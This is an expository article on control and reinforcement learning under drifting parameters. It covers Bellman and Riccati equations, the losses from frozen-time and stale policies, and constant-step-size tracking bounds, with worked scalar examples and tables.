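# Tracking an optimal policy over an infinite horizon while the environment's parameters drift

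## Control problems whose parameters change over time

A controller is a rule that turns the measured state of a system into an input, such as a ship's heading into a rudder angle. Engineers compute such rules from a mathematical model, and the best rule depends on the model's parameters. These parameters can change while the system runs, as machines wear, wind picks up, or traffic shifts. Padakandla (2020), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments*, gives the example of a road junction where the queues are the state, the duration of the green signal is the action, and the rate at which vehicles arrive varies with the time of day and with events in the city. A green phase that clears the morning queue may be too short in the evening.

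Drift is a gradual or abrupt change in the parameters that set a system's dynamics or costs. Most methods for controlling a drifting system start from one of two older models with fixed parameters: the Markov decision process, common in reinforcement learning (the study of programs that learn to act from observed states and costs), and the linear quadratic regulator, common in control engineering.

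### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process is a system that moves at random from state to state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the current action. Csáji and Monostori (2008), in *Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning in Changing Markovian Environments*, build it from a finite set of states x, a finite set of actions u, a transition function p(y | x, u) that gives the probability of arriving in state y, an immediate cost g(x, u), and a discount factor α, at least 0 and less than 1. A policy π assigns an action to every state. (It may also assign probabilities to several actions.) The cost-to-go of a policy is the expected discounted sum of everything it will pay from state x onwards:

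J^π(x) = E[ g(x₀, u₀) + α·g(x₁, u₁) + α²·g(x₂, u₂) + … ], with x₀ = x.

With α = 0.9, a cost 22 steps ahead counts for about a tenth of the same cost now. Many authors maximise rewards instead of minimising costs, which only flips the sign. The other usual criterion for an endless process is the average cost per step, which is the limit of (1/N) times the expected total over N steps as N grows. Under this criterion, costs in the distant future count as much as costs now, so a bad first hour does not change the average.

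The smallest achievable cost-to-go, J*, satisfies an equation that carries the name of Richard Bellman, who introduced these processes in 1957. Define the Bellman operator T, which takes any function J of the state and returns another:

(TJ)(x) = min over u of [ g(x, u) + α·Σ_y p(y | x, u)·J(y) ].

Applying T to J means choosing the action that minimises the cost of one step plus the cost of everything after it, assuming that J gives the later cost correctly. J* is the only fixed point of T, meaning the only function that T leaves unchanged. The greedy policy for J*, which picks the minimising action in every state using J* for the later cost, is optimal.

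T is also a contraction. If we apply it to two functions J₁ and J₂, the largest gap between the results is at most α times the largest gap between J₁ and J₂. For any given action, the immediate cost is the same in both calculations, so the results differ only by α times the difference between an average of J₁ and an average of J₂ with the same weights. That difference cannot exceed the largest gap between J₁ and J₂, and taking the minimum over actions cannot widen the gap. Repeated application of T, known as value iteration, therefore approaches J* from any starting guess. Guaranteeing a tenfold reduction in the error takes 22 rounds at α = 0.9 and 230 at α = 0.99.

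Each setting of the parameters has its own operator and fixed point. An update pulls the estimate towards the current fixed point, but drift moves that point in the meantime. Khodadadian (2026), in *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points*, states the problem this way for linear updates. There is one contraction per time step, and the learner sees only a noisy evaluation of the current one. Under some conditions on the process, this includes estimating the discounted value of a fixed policy in a changing environment.

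### The linear quadratic regulator

Where the state is a position, a temperature or a speed, a finite list of states is awkward. The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) uses vectors instead. In the version that Fisher and Annaswamy (2026), in *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize*, work with, the state x and the input u evolve as

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t) + w(t+1),

where A and B are matrices and w is random noise with mean zero, independent from step to step. Each step costs xᵀQx + uᵀRu. The matrix Q sets the price of being away from the target state, which is zero, and R sets the price of control effort. The aim is the smallest long-run average cost. The best policy is a linear feedback, u = −K·x, and the matrix K, the gain, comes from a second matrix P:

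K = (R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA,

P = Q + AᵀPA − AᵀPB(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA.

The equation for P is the discrete algebraic Riccati equation. Noise raises the cost but appears in neither formula, so the same gain is optimal whatever the noise level.

The two models are more similar than they look. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the Riccati equation is the Bellman equation restricted to quadratic functions, so xᵀPx corresponds to J*. But his regulator has no discounting, so the convergence of value iteration depends on the existence of a gain that stabilises the system rather than on α.

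### A one-dimensional example

The smallest useful case has a single number as its state:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + noise, with cost x² + u² per step.

x can be thought of as a deviation from course, and a is the parameter that drifts. Without control, the deviation dies out if a is between 0 and 1, stays the same if a = 1, and grows by a fifth at every step if a = 1.2.

Suppose that the cost-to-go, leaving noise aside, is p·x² for some positive number p. (Written alone, p is this number; written with arguments, it is a transition probability.) The best input now minimises x² + u² + p(ax + u)². Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −kx with k = ap/(1 + p). Putting this input back into the sum and matching it with p·x² gives p = 1 + a²p/(1 + p), or

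p² − a²p − 1 = 0,

which has one positive root, p = (a² + √(a⁴ + 4))/2. At a = 1 this is the golden ratio, 1.618, and the gain is 0.618. At a = 1.2 the gain is 0.794.

| a | p | optimal gain k | a − k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.370 | 0.462 | 0.338 |
| 1.0 | 1.618 | 0.618 | 0.382 |
| 1.2 | 1.952 | 0.794 | 0.406 |
| 1.4 | 2.380 | 0.986 | 0.414 |

The last column shows the fraction of a deviation that remains after one step under control. This fraction barely changes because the optimal gain rises almost as fast as *a* does.

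Any fixed gain k, optimal or not, keeps the system stable if a − k lies strictly between −1 and 1. The cost coefficient of a stable gain is (1 + k²)/(1 − (a − k)²), a special case of a formula that Bertsekas gives for every stable linear policy. With noise of variance σ², the average cost per step is σ² times this coefficient. For a = 1 and k = 0.618, the formula gives 1.618, the optimal coefficient.

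With a = 1 and a starting value of p = 0, value iteration repeatedly applies p → 1 + a²p/(1 + p) and produces 1, 1.5, 1.6, 1.615, 1.618. Close to the solution, each round multiplies the error by (a − k)², about 0.146. This factor corresponds to α in the discounted case.

### How the parameters move

In the mildest kind of drift, the parameters change slowly and continuously. Lecarpentier and Rachelson (2019), in *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, consider a glider planning a path through a changing atmosphere, or a vehicle choosing a route through changing congestion. They bound the speed of change with two constants. Between times t and t′, the reward for any step may change by at most L_r·|t − t′|, and the transition probabilities by at most L_p·|t − t′|. The change in transition probabilities is measured by the least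 average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. In the scalar example, if a can change by at most 0.001 per step, it takes at least 200 steps to go from 1 to 1.2.

In a gearbox that shifts, or an aircraft that passes from one flight regime to another, the parameters instead jump between a few modes and stay constant in between. Padakandla models the general case as a family of Markov decision processes with the same states and actions, together with a list of changepoints at which one process replaces another. If the modes recur, a controller should retain what it learned about each one, because that knowledge is useful again when the mode returns. Run and Ding (2026) stress this point in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, a survey of pretrained decision models that adapt through their record of recent interaction, without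 any change to their weights. After one-way degradation, however, the old record is only misleading.

Finally, the change may follow no pattern. In some models, an adversary chooses the costs at each step, and a guarantee must hold for every sequence the adversary could produce. Other assumptions fall between this extreme and slow drift, limiting the amount of change without describing its shape. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, allow rewards and transition probabilities to change as long as the total change over the run stays within a variation budget. Csáji and Monostori let both vary forever, provided the accumulated changes remain bounded in the limit.

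These limits allow different kinds of drift. A budget of 0.2 on the total movement of a is used up by one jump from 1 to 1.2, or by 200 steps of 0.001. Under a rate limit of 0.001 per step, a cannot make that jump but can move back and forth indefinitely. The difference matters a good deal for a plant with no shutdown date, because any steady drift eventually exhausts a fixed budget. Khodadadian uses a third measure, the sum of the squared movements of the fixed point, which is larger when the same change happens suddenly. In the example, the Riccati solution p moves by 0.334 as a goes from 1 to 1.2, which adds 0.112 to the sum if it happens in one jump and 0.0011 if it is spread evenly over 100 steps.

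The best policy can jump even when the parameters drift smoothly. The optimal gain in the scalar example varies smoothly with a, but when the set of actions is finite, two actions can be nearly tied, and a tiny change in the parameters then switches which is better. *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (2026) treats drift as a continuous path through discounted processes. It calls these switching points kinks and distinguishes them from the path's length and its curvature, the change in the rate of drift.

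### What the designer knows

The problem's difficulty depends at least as much on what the controller knows about the parameters as on how they drift. The most favorable assumption is that the controller always knows their current values. Lecarpentier and Rachelson make this assumption and give their planning program a correct snapshot of the process at every decision, plus the constants L_p and L_r, but no forecast. Even then, there may be no optimal policy that stays the same over time, whereas a discounted process with fixed parameters always has one.

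When a system has a few known modes, the designer may know the parameter values for each mode but not which mode is active. The designer can then do most of the work in advance. Bertsekas describes gain scheduling, in which engineers compute a separate controller for each set of parameter values and the system switches controllers when it detects a change. In the scalar example, the system would store the gains 0.618 and 0.794 and decide which one applies. This decision is harder when the mode can change at any moment. *Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2025) allows a change at every time step and contrasts this with earlier work that assumed the length of each segment between changes.

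In the case with the least prior knowledge, the designer knows neither the parameters nor a bound on how much they change, and can only use the observed states, inputs and costs. Old observations become less useful at an unknown rate. Using too few observations makes the estimate noisy, but using too many makes it describe a system that has since changed.

### Two aims, and an early root

Researchers judge a controller under drift in two ways. Some want its policy to stay close to the best one for the current parameters for as long as the system runs, and they measure how far the policy, or the estimate behind it, is from that moving target. Others fix a number of steps T and try to limit regret, the difference between the controller's total loss over those steps and a benchmark's. Padakandla divides the field roughly along this line. The two aims overlap but favour different behaviour. A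 controller that performs badly for a thousand steps and well from then on may suit the owner of a plant that will run for decades, but its regret over the first thousand steps includes all of the early loss.

Åström and Wittenmark (1973), in *On Self-Tuning Regulators*, analysed an algorithm that estimates a system's parameters by least squares while the system runs, and uses the estimates to compute the control law that minimises the variance of the output. Treating the current estimates as exact in this way is called certainty equivalence. They proved that if the estimates converge, the resulting control law is the same one that would be computed from the true parameters. They found this somewhat surprising because the least-squares estimates are biased. Fisher and Annaswamy trace today's work on adaptive LQR back to this paper.

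Self-tuning regulators soon reached industry. Åström (1975), in *Self-Tuning Regulators*, listed a paper machine, an ore crusher and a supertanker among the applications. The tanker's autopilot had by then run for more than a year. The simplest version of the regulator took at most 30 lines of Fortran.

The 1973 theorems, however, concern parameters that are unknown but constant. Plain least squares gives every observation equal weight, so after ten thousand steps a new measurement barely moves the estimate. This suits a constant parameter but not one that drifts. Åström's list of settings an engineer must choose in advance already includes a remedy, the rate at which the estimator exponentially reduces the weight of past data.

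## Which policy is the target, and what an outdated policy costs

Suppose a driver at four o'clock must choose between a motorway and a local road for a ten-stage trip, with no way to switch later. The motorway currently costs 1 per stage and the local road 1.2. If traffic stayed as it is, the trip would cost 10 by motorway and 12 by local road. But rush hour is starting, and the motorway's cost rises by 0.1 with each stage, so the motorway trip costs 14.5. The local road is therefore the better choice, even though the motorway is optimal for the four o'clock traffic.

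The driver followed the frozen-time optimal policy, which would be optimal for ever if the parameters kept their current values. The time-varying optimal policy takes the whole future path of the parameters into account. Let T_t be the Bellman operator with the costs and transition probabilities of time t. The frozen-time optimal value J*_t and the time-varying optimal value V_t satisfy

J*_t = T_t J*_t,  V_t = T_t V_{t+1}.

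The first equation contains only current parameters. In the second, the current value depends on the value one step later, and so on without end. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that a deterministic policy can achieve this optimum even if the discount factor also varies, but its actions depend on the time as well as the state.

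The linear quadratic regulator has the same structure. Over a fixed number of steps, the Riccati recursion starts from a terminal condition and runs backwards, carrying information about future costs to the present (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). An infinite horizon has no last step to start from. *Energy-Gain Control of Time-Varying Systems* (Sun and Cantoni, 2025) studies a related problem with worst-case disturbances and calls the standard solutions "somewhat impractical" because they depend on all future parameters. This difficulty goes away when the parameters vary in a known pattern, such as a periodic one.

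In the scalar example, suppose that *a* jumps from 1 to 1.2 at a known time and stays there. From the jump onwards p is 1.952, so the best gain for the last step before it is 1.952/2.952 = 0.661, compared with a frozen-time gain of 0.618. The best gain is 0.624 one step earlier and 0.619 the step before that. A controller that ignores the jump until it happens incurs a single expected loss of about 0.4% of one step's cost. Foresight helps little here because feedback corrects each deviation within a few steps. It helped the driver much more because the driver could not correct the choice of road.

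Most methods pursue the frozen-time policy because their data come from the past and present. Lecarpentier and Rachelson point out that a learner can revisit a state but cannot explore the future, and that forecasts are often poor. The frozen-time target is also simpler to compute. *Infinite-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Control by Forward Propagation of the Differential Riccati Equation* (Prach, Tekinalp and Bernstein, 2015) runs the Riccati equation forwards in time, which requires no future parameters. When the parameters are constant, the solution converges exponentially to the frozen-time one. Approaching the time-varying optimum requires a forecast of the parameters, or at least a limit on how much they change, and planning methods use both.

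### How far drift moves the optimal value

The loss from ignoring the future depends on how fast the frozen-time optimal value moves. Csáji and Monostori bound this movement for discounted processes. Suppose that no single step costs more than G in absolute value, and write ‖·‖ for the largest absolute value over all states. If every immediate cost changes by at most δ_g, then

‖J*₁ − J*₂‖ ≤ δ_g/(1−α).

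For transition probabilities, let δ_p be the sum of the absolute changes over all next states, for whichever state and action has the largest sum. Moving a probability of 0.01 from one next state to another gives δ_p = 0.02. The bound is

‖J*₁ − J*₂‖ ≤ αG·δ_p/(1−α)².

At each state, both proofs compare the two processes under the same action, the optimal one for whichever process has the lower value there. Δ is the largest gap between the optimal values. When only costs change, the immediate costs differ by at most δ_g and the later costs by at most αΔ, so Δ ≤ δ_g + αΔ. When only probabilities change, they reweight later costs of at most G/(1−α), so Δ ≤ αδ_p·G/(1−α) + αΔ. Solving for Δ gives the two bounds.

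At α = 0.9, the multiplier is 10 for a change in costs and 90G for a change in probabilities. At α = 0.99, these become 100 and 9,900G. An earlier bound for probabilities also grew with the number of states. If a single action in a 100-state process now leads with certainty to a different state, the new bound is 50 times smaller than the earlier one.

Csáji and Monostori also found in an experiment that changes in the dynamics were more damaging than changes in costs. They ran SARSA, an algorithm that learns the values of actions from experience, on 1,000 random grids with mines to avoid and a goal to reach. The average cost of an episode was −55.5 in a fixed environment (reaching the goal earned 100). Random fluctuations of up to 50 in every cost raised it to −42.7. When the agent instead moved in a random direction with a fluctuating probability of up to 0.5, the average cost rose to −16.7.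 They attribute this to the agent losing control over where it goes. However, these parameters fluctuated around fixed values rather than drifting away from them.

Similar bounds hold without discounting. *Near-Optimal Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2022) considers problems that end at a goal and bounds the change in optimal cost by (δ_g + B·δ_p)·H. H is an upper bound on the expected number of steps to the goal and replaces 1/(1−α), while B is an upper bound on the expected cost of reaching it and replaces G/(1−α). For example, if each attempt from a state costs 1 and reaches the goal with probability 0.01, the expected cost is 100. If the probability falls to 0.009, the expected cost rises by about 11, within the bound of 20.

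The discount factor can drift too, for instance if it reflects an interest rate. For a change from α₁ to α₂, Csáji and Monostori obtain

‖J*₁ − J*₂‖ ≤ G·|α₁ − α₂| / ((1−α₁)(1−α₂)).

If a single state costs 1 per step forever, its value is 1/(1−α), so raising the discount factor α from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the value from 10 to 100. This increase of 90 is exactly the maximum the bound allows. No fixed multiple of the change in α bounds the change in value in every case, because the value grows without limit as α approaches 1. Such a multiple does exist if α stays below some ceiling less than 1. Csáji and Monostori also show how to replace a change in the discount factor with a change in costs. In this example, keeping α at 0.9 and raising the cost per step from 1 to 10 also gives a value of 100.

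### The loss from following the frozen-time policy

Suppose that at every step a controller knows the current parameters exactly and applies the frozen-time optimal policy. Let D be the most that J* can change in one step. The controller's loss relative to the time-varying optimum follows from two comparisons with J*_t.

The first concerns the time-varying optimum. Since V_t = T_t V_{t+1} and J*_t = T_t J*_t, the contraction property gives

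‖V_t − J*_t‖ ≤ α‖V_{t+1} − J*_t‖ ≤ α(‖V_{t+1} − J*_{t+1}‖ + D).

If e is the largest such gap at any time, then e ≤ α(e + D), and so e ≤ αD/(1−α).

For the second, let W_t be the cost that the controller actually pays from time t onwards. Its action at time t is optimal for the frozen process, so one step of that action followed by J*_t gives J*_t again. The same action followed by W_{t+1} gives W_t. The two therefore differ by at most α‖W_{t+1} − J*_t‖, and the argument continues as before to the same limit, αD/(1−α). Adding the two gaps gives

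W_t − V_t ≤ 2αD/(1−α).

The bound does not depend on how long the system runs. For example, if α = 0.9, costs lie between 0 and 1, and transition probabilities change by δ_p = 0.0001 per step, then D is at most 90 × 0.0001 = 0.009, and the loss is at most 2 × 0.9 × 0.009/0.1 = 0.162. The largest possible cost-to-go is 10, so ignoring future drift adds at most about 1.6% of that maximum.

With α = 0.99 and the same drift, D can be as large as 0.99, and the bound on the loss is 196. This bound is useless because the largest possible cost-to-go is 100, so no policy can lose more than that. The drift would have to be 121 times slower to bring the bound back to 1.6% of the largest possible cost-to-go. It would have to be that much slower because the multiplier for probabilities contains 1/(1−α)² and the loss formula multiplies by another 1/(1−α), while the largest possible cost-to-go grows only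 as 1/(1−α).

A sharper bound on D barely helps. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, derive the best possible bound on the value error that a wrong model causes. The older proof lets the error in the predicted state distribution grow by δ_p at every step, which soon amounts to more than all the probability there is. They instead track the overlap between the true and predicted distributions, which keeps at least a fraction 1 − δ_p/2 of its size at each step. For costs between 0 and 1, with only the transition probabilities wrong, the value error of any policy is at most

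1/(1−α) − 1/(1−α(1−δ_p/2)).

For the drift above at α = 0.99, this reduces D to 0.493 and the bound on the loss to 97.5, which is still almost the whole scale. Nearly all of this improvement comes from a factor of one half that the older lemma already had. The new formula matters more for large errors. With δ_p = 0.1 and α = 0.99, the older lemma bounds the value error by 495, and the new formula bounds it by 83.

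When the drift is uneven, the derivation gives a more informative bound. If D_s is the amount J* moves between times s and s+1, the loss from time t is at most 2(αD_t + α²D_{t+1} + α³D_{t+2} + …). The sum includes only future movement because the controller uses the current parameters, which already reflect every past change.

### Acting on old values or an old model

Real controllers learn of changes late. Suppose that a controller has a value function J instead of the current J*, and chooses the greedy action for it. Csáji and Monostori quote a standard result: if π is that greedy policy, then

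‖J^π − J*‖ ≤ (2α/(1−α))·‖J − J*‖.

The loss here is relative to the frozen-time optimum. At α = 0.9 the multiplier is 18, and at α = 0.99 it is 198. Combining this with their bounds on the movement of J*, they obtain a limit on the loss when J comes from an outdated model:

(2α/(1−α))·[ δ_g/(1−α) + αG·δ_p/(1−α)² ].

With α = 0.9, G = 1 and a model 100 steps old (so δ_p = 0.01), this gives 16.2, which exceeds the whole scale of 10.

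A controller that keeps the old model's optimal policy has a much better guarantee. Lobel and Parr show that its loss is at most twice the value error of a fixed policy between the two models. For the same model, that value error is at most 0.431 and the loss at most 0.861. The multiplier of 18 is larger because it has to cover any inaccurate J, including one that no model would produce, whereas Lobel and Parr use the fact that the old policy was optimal for its own model. The gap between the two guarantees therefore doesn't show that using fresh information is harmful.

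Large multipliers in loss bounds sometimes reflect real losses rather than loose proofs. In a fixed environment, value iteration with an error of at most ε per round can produce a policy that loses up to 2αε/(1−α)². Scherrer and Lesner (2012), in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, argue that this bound is tight, and reduce it to as little as 2αε/(1−α) by computing policies that vary with time.

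Typical losses can still be far below the worst case. Csáji and Monostori used reinforcement learning to train a scheduler for 20 resources and a few dozen jobs, then introduced disruptions such as the breakdown of a resource. Continuing from the obsolete value function worked much better than relearning from scratch. They later extended the ε-MDPs of Szita, Takács and Lörincz (2002), in which transition probabilities vary near a fixed base, to (ε,δ)-MDPs, in which costs also vary.

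A controller with an outdated model and an outdated value function must choose how far ahead to plan with the model before relying on the value function. *Suboptimality Analysis of Receding-Horizon Quadratic Control With Unknown Linear Systems* (Shi, Tsiamis and De Schutter, 2026) studies this choice for linear systems with quadratic costs. Its bound suggests that in many cases the best horizon is either one step or infinite, depending on which error is larger.

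### Why the best action can jump

None of these bounds limits how much the policy itself changes. Consider one state with two actions that both return to it. The first has cost 1, and the second has cost θ, which falls smoothly from 1.01 to 0.99. With α = 0.9, the optimal value min(1, θ)/(1−α) stays at 10 until θ reaches 1 and then falls smoothly to 9.9. The best action switches abruptly from the first to the second when θ falls below 1.

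The optimal value is the minimum of several action values that each vary continuously with the parameters, so it also varies continuously, even where the best action switches. Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Model approximation in MDPs with unbounded per-step cost*, accordingly separate the question of whether the optimal policy is continuous in the model from that of how much performance is lost by using an approximate model.

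The jump itself does little harm. A controller that keeps the first action forever once θ reaches 0.99 loses 0.1 out of 10, and the loss right after the switch is close to zero. Counting the states in which a controller chooses the wrong action can therefore greatly exaggerate its loss.

Away from ties between actions, a slightly wrong value function causes no loss. If J is within e of J*, each action value computed from J is wrong by at most αe, so the greedy action is optimal whenever the best action's true value exceeds the second best's by more than 2αe. This margin shrinks to zero near a switching point, so no fixed e > 0 guarantees the right action throughout a drift that crosses one.

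### The cost of a stale gain

The bounds so far assume that the cost per step is bounded by G, but the linear quadratic regulator has no such bound. Bozkurt and colleagues point out that the largest gap between two different quadratic value functions, taken over all states, is infinite, so they divide the gap at each state by a weight that can grow with the state. The scalar example doesn't need this weighting because it measures the loss in average cost, which is a single number.

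Let k* be the optimal gain for the current *a*, and k the gain in use. From the state x = 1, one step with input −k followed by optimal control costs 1 + k² + p(a−k)², leaving noise aside. This is a quadratic function of k with leading coefficient 1+p. By the Bellman equation, its minimum is p, at k = k*. Therefore

1 + k² + p(a−k)² = p + (1+p)(k−k*)².

Moving the terms in p to one side and dividing by 1−(a−k)² gives the difference between the cost coefficient of k and the optimal coefficient p:

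excess cost = (1+p)(k−k*)² / (1−(a−k)²) per unit of noise variance.

*Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) uses the matrix version of this formula. The numerator contains the square of the gain error, so small errors raise the cost very little. The denominator falls to zero as the system approaches instability.

With the gain 0.618, tuned for a = 1, the average costs per unit of noise variance are as follows.

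| actual a | optimal cost | cost with k = 0.618 | excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.370 | 1.429 | 4.3% |
| 1.0 | 1.618 | 1.618 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 1.774 | 1.800 | 1.5% |
| 1.2 | 1.952 | 2.090 | 7.0% |
| 1.4 | 2.380 | 3.557 | 49% |
| 1.6 | 2.904 | 38.66 | 1,231% |

The stale gain no longer stabilises the system once *a* reaches 1.618, where *a* − *k* = 1. If *a* rises by 0.001 per step, the excess cost is 7% after 200 steps and 49% after 400, and the system loses stability after 618. These percentages are long-run averages, calculated as if *a* stopped at each value. An operator who watched only the average cost would see little reason for concern during the first 200 steps.

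The direction of the error also matters. At *a* = 1, the gain tuned for *a* = 1.2 has a cost 5.2% above the optimum, but it keeps the system stable until *a* reaches 1.794. If *a* is more likely to rise than to fall, the extra stability margin may be worth the higher cost.

Mania and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off. If the estimates of A and B are wrong by at most ε, the excess cost of certainty equivalence is at most proportional to ε² when ε is small enough. For an earlier robust design, which allows for errors in the model, the bound on excess cost is proportional to ε but holds for larger errors. Certainty equivalence is therefore the better choice for a controller that keeps its estimates accurate, and the robust design is safer for one whose estimates lag behind the drifting parameters.

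How small ε must be depends on the system. Mania and colleagues give the example of a system whose state stays where it is unless the input moves it, x(t+1) = x(t) + b·u(t), with b close to zero. In the scalar cost formula, halving b from 0.02 to 0.01 roughly doubles the optimal cost, from 50.5 to 100.5 per unit of noise variance. Reducing b by another 0.01 brings it to zero, where the input has no effect and no gain stabilises the system.

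## Tracking value functions with a step size that never shrinks

Many learners have no model to plan with and estimate values directly from the states and costs they observe. For a fixed policy, the standard method is temporal-difference learning (TD). After the system pays a cost g in state x and moves to state y, the learner replaces its estimate J(x) with

(1−η)·J(x) + η·[g + α·J(y)].

The expression in square brackets is a one-sample estimate of the output of that policy's Bellman operator. The step size η, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the newest observation and largely determines how well the estimate follows a moving target.

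### Why a shrinking step loses the target

The usual convergence proofs place two conditions on a step size that shrinks to zero. The step sizes must add up to infinity, so that the learner can get away from any starting guess, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that the noise eventually averages out. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … meets both. Padakandla points out that these proofs also assume that transition probabilities and rewards stay constant.

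Suppose a learner observes its target directly, with some noise. With a step size of 1/t, its estimate is the plain average of all observations so far. If the target rises by 0.001 per step, this average is roughly the target's value halfway through the record, so it lags by 5 after 10,000 steps and by 50 after 100,000. If the target instead jumps after 10,000 steps, the average needs another 10,000 steps to cover half the distance and 90,000 to cover nine tenths. With a constant step size of 0.05, the estimate covers half the distance in about 14 steps and nine tenths in about 45.

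TD falls further behind because its observations contain its own old estimates. In a process with a single state, α = 0.9, and a cost that rises by 0.0001 per step, the frozen-time value rises by 0.001 per step. Over 10,000 steps the value rises by 10, but with a step size of 1/t the estimate rises by only about 0.9. With a step size that shrinks more slowly, such as 1/√t, the lag still grows, but more slowly, reaching about 1 after 10,000 steps and 10 after a million.

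Shrinking steps do work if the changes in the environment shrink faster. Walton (2020), in *An Adiabatic Theorem for Policy Tracking with TD-learning*, analyses step sizes of t^(−a) when the transition probabilities change by an amount of order t^(−b) at step t. If the system keeps visiting every state reasonably often, the error at time T is at most of order

T^(−(b−a)) + √(log T)·T^(−a/2).

The first term is lag and the second is noise. With a = 1/2 and b = 1, the lag shrinks as T^(−1/2) and the noise, ignoring the logarithm, as T^(−1/4). The environment can still change a great deal in total, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum. But if the drift is steady, b = 0 and the lag does not vanish for any shrinking step size.

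Drift also changes how often a learner following a single run of the system visits each state, and the learner updates only the states it visits. The theorem in Walton's title bounds the gap between the actual distribution over states and the stationary distribution, which gives the long-run frequencies that the current transition probabilities would produce. If those probabilities move by at most φ per step, the gap is at most φρ/(1−ρ)² in the long run. Here ρ, which must be below 1, is the largest distance between the next-state distributions of any two states, and both ρ and φ are measured as half the sum of absolute differences. For φ = 0.0001 and ρ = 0.9, the gap is at most 0.009. Slow, steady drift therefore keeps the visiting frequencies close to the stationary ones, and it is the shrinking step size that harms tracking.

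### The trade-off between lag and noise

With a constant step size, the weight of an old observation fades at the same rate however long the system has run. Khodadadian studies the general form of this update,

x(t+1) = (1−η)·x(t) + η·[F_t(x(t)) + noise],

where each F_t is an affine map (a matrix times x, plus a constant vector) with its own fixed point. The contraction margin κ says how strongly the maps contract: each one multiplies distances by at most 1−κ. For discounted values, κ = 1−α.

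Each update multiplies the old error by at most 1−ηκ, adds η times the new noise, and then the target moves. In one dimension, with a target that moves by v per step, the lag settles where the correction ηκ·lag equals the new movement v. The lag is therefore v/(ηκ). Independent noise of variance σ² leaves the estimate with a variance of ησ²/(κ(2−ηκ)). The mean squared error is the squared lag plus this variance. For κ = 0.1, σ² = 1 and v = 0.001:

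| step size η | lag | squared lag | variance from noise | mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | 100 | 0.005 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0.050 | 1.05 |
| 0.027 | 0.37 | 0.137 | 0.135 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.503 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 5.26 | 5.26 |

The error never goes to zero, but it does not grow with time. A step size that is too small increases the error more than one that is too large. Here, a step size about four times the best one roughly doubles the error, while one about a quarter of the best multiplies it by more than five.

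### Khodadadian's bound

Real targets have many components and move unevenly. Khodadadian's main theorem covers both complications by bounding the total expected squared error over T steps:

total ≤ ‖x(1) − x*(1)‖²/(ηκ) + ητσ²T/(κ(2−ηκ)) + W/(η²κ²).

The first term comes from the error in the starting guess and does not grow with T. With the step size of 0.027, a starting error of 10 adds about 37,000 to the total, or only 0.037 per step over a million steps.

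The second term comes from noise. The factor τ is 1 for independent noise and larger when errors persist from one step to the next. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation falls geometrically with the time between them, τ is 19.

The last term corresponds to the lag. It contains W, the sum of the target's squared movements, and has η² in its denominator, so halving the step size η quadruples the term.

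The proof depends on the maps being affine, because the error then splits into a part that the noise does not affect and a random part with mean zero, and the cross terms between them vanish on average. Hadiji, Sachs and Guzmán (2026) had already proved the bound for updates without noise. The same trade-off appears in optimisation. Khodadadian cites Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2023), who bound the error at each step of stochastic gradient descent towards a moving minimum by a noise term proportional to η plus a movement term proportional to 1/η². He also places Kumar, Borkar and Shetty's (2019) analysis of constant-step tracking in this line of work.

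To find a good step size, Khodadadian assumes a correct starting guess and replaces 2−ηκ with 1, which makes the noise term larger and the algebra simpler. The best choice for this looser bound is

η = (2W/(κτσ²T))^(1/3),

as long as it does not exceed 1, and the total error is then less than 2(τσ²T)^(2/3)·W^(1/3)/κ^(4/3). Under steady drift, W is v²T, so T cancels and the step size suits a system with no end date. For the values in the table, the formula gives a step size of about 0.027 and a mean squared error of at most about 0.43. The unsimplified theorem gives 0.27 for the same step size, which is exactly the long-run error in the one-dimensional case. Minimising the unsimplified bound instead gives a step size of 0.034 and an error of 0.26, so the simplification costs very little.

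If the target moves eight times as fast, the best step size and the error bound both become four times as large. Shrinking the margin κ raises the error bound more. With the same movement and noise, lowering κ to 0.01 raises it from 0.43 to 9.3.

The last term far overestimates the error from an isolated jump. After a single jump of size 1, the one-dimensional tracker with η = 0.027 accumulates a squared error of about 185, but the bound allows 136,000. The bound is that large because it covers the worst case, in which the target keeps moving in the same direction and each movement adds to the tracker's remaining lag. A step size tuned with this formula for a target that rarely jumps will therefore be larger than necessary.

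Khodadadian also proves a limit on what any method can achieve, using a one-dimensional target with Gaussian noise. He builds the target out of small triangular bumps that may point up or down. The bumps are so small relative to the noise that no estimator can reliably tell their direction, even with the whole record in hand, and each wrong guess adds a fixed amount of error. For independent noise, the total error in the worst case is at least

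(1/4096)·(σ²T)^(2/3)·W^(1/3)/κ^(4/3),

provided that W lies within a certain range. The drift in the example is inside this range once the run exceeds about 1,200 steps. A constant step size therefore achieves the best possible dependence on noise, movement and margin, although it uses only past observations. The constants are far apart, however. In the example the lower limit is 0.00005 per step and the upper one 0.43, a ratio of about 8,000. A second lower bound shows that the factor τ^(2/3) is also unavoidable for slow enough drift. With a correlation of 0.9, it makes the error bound seven times as large.

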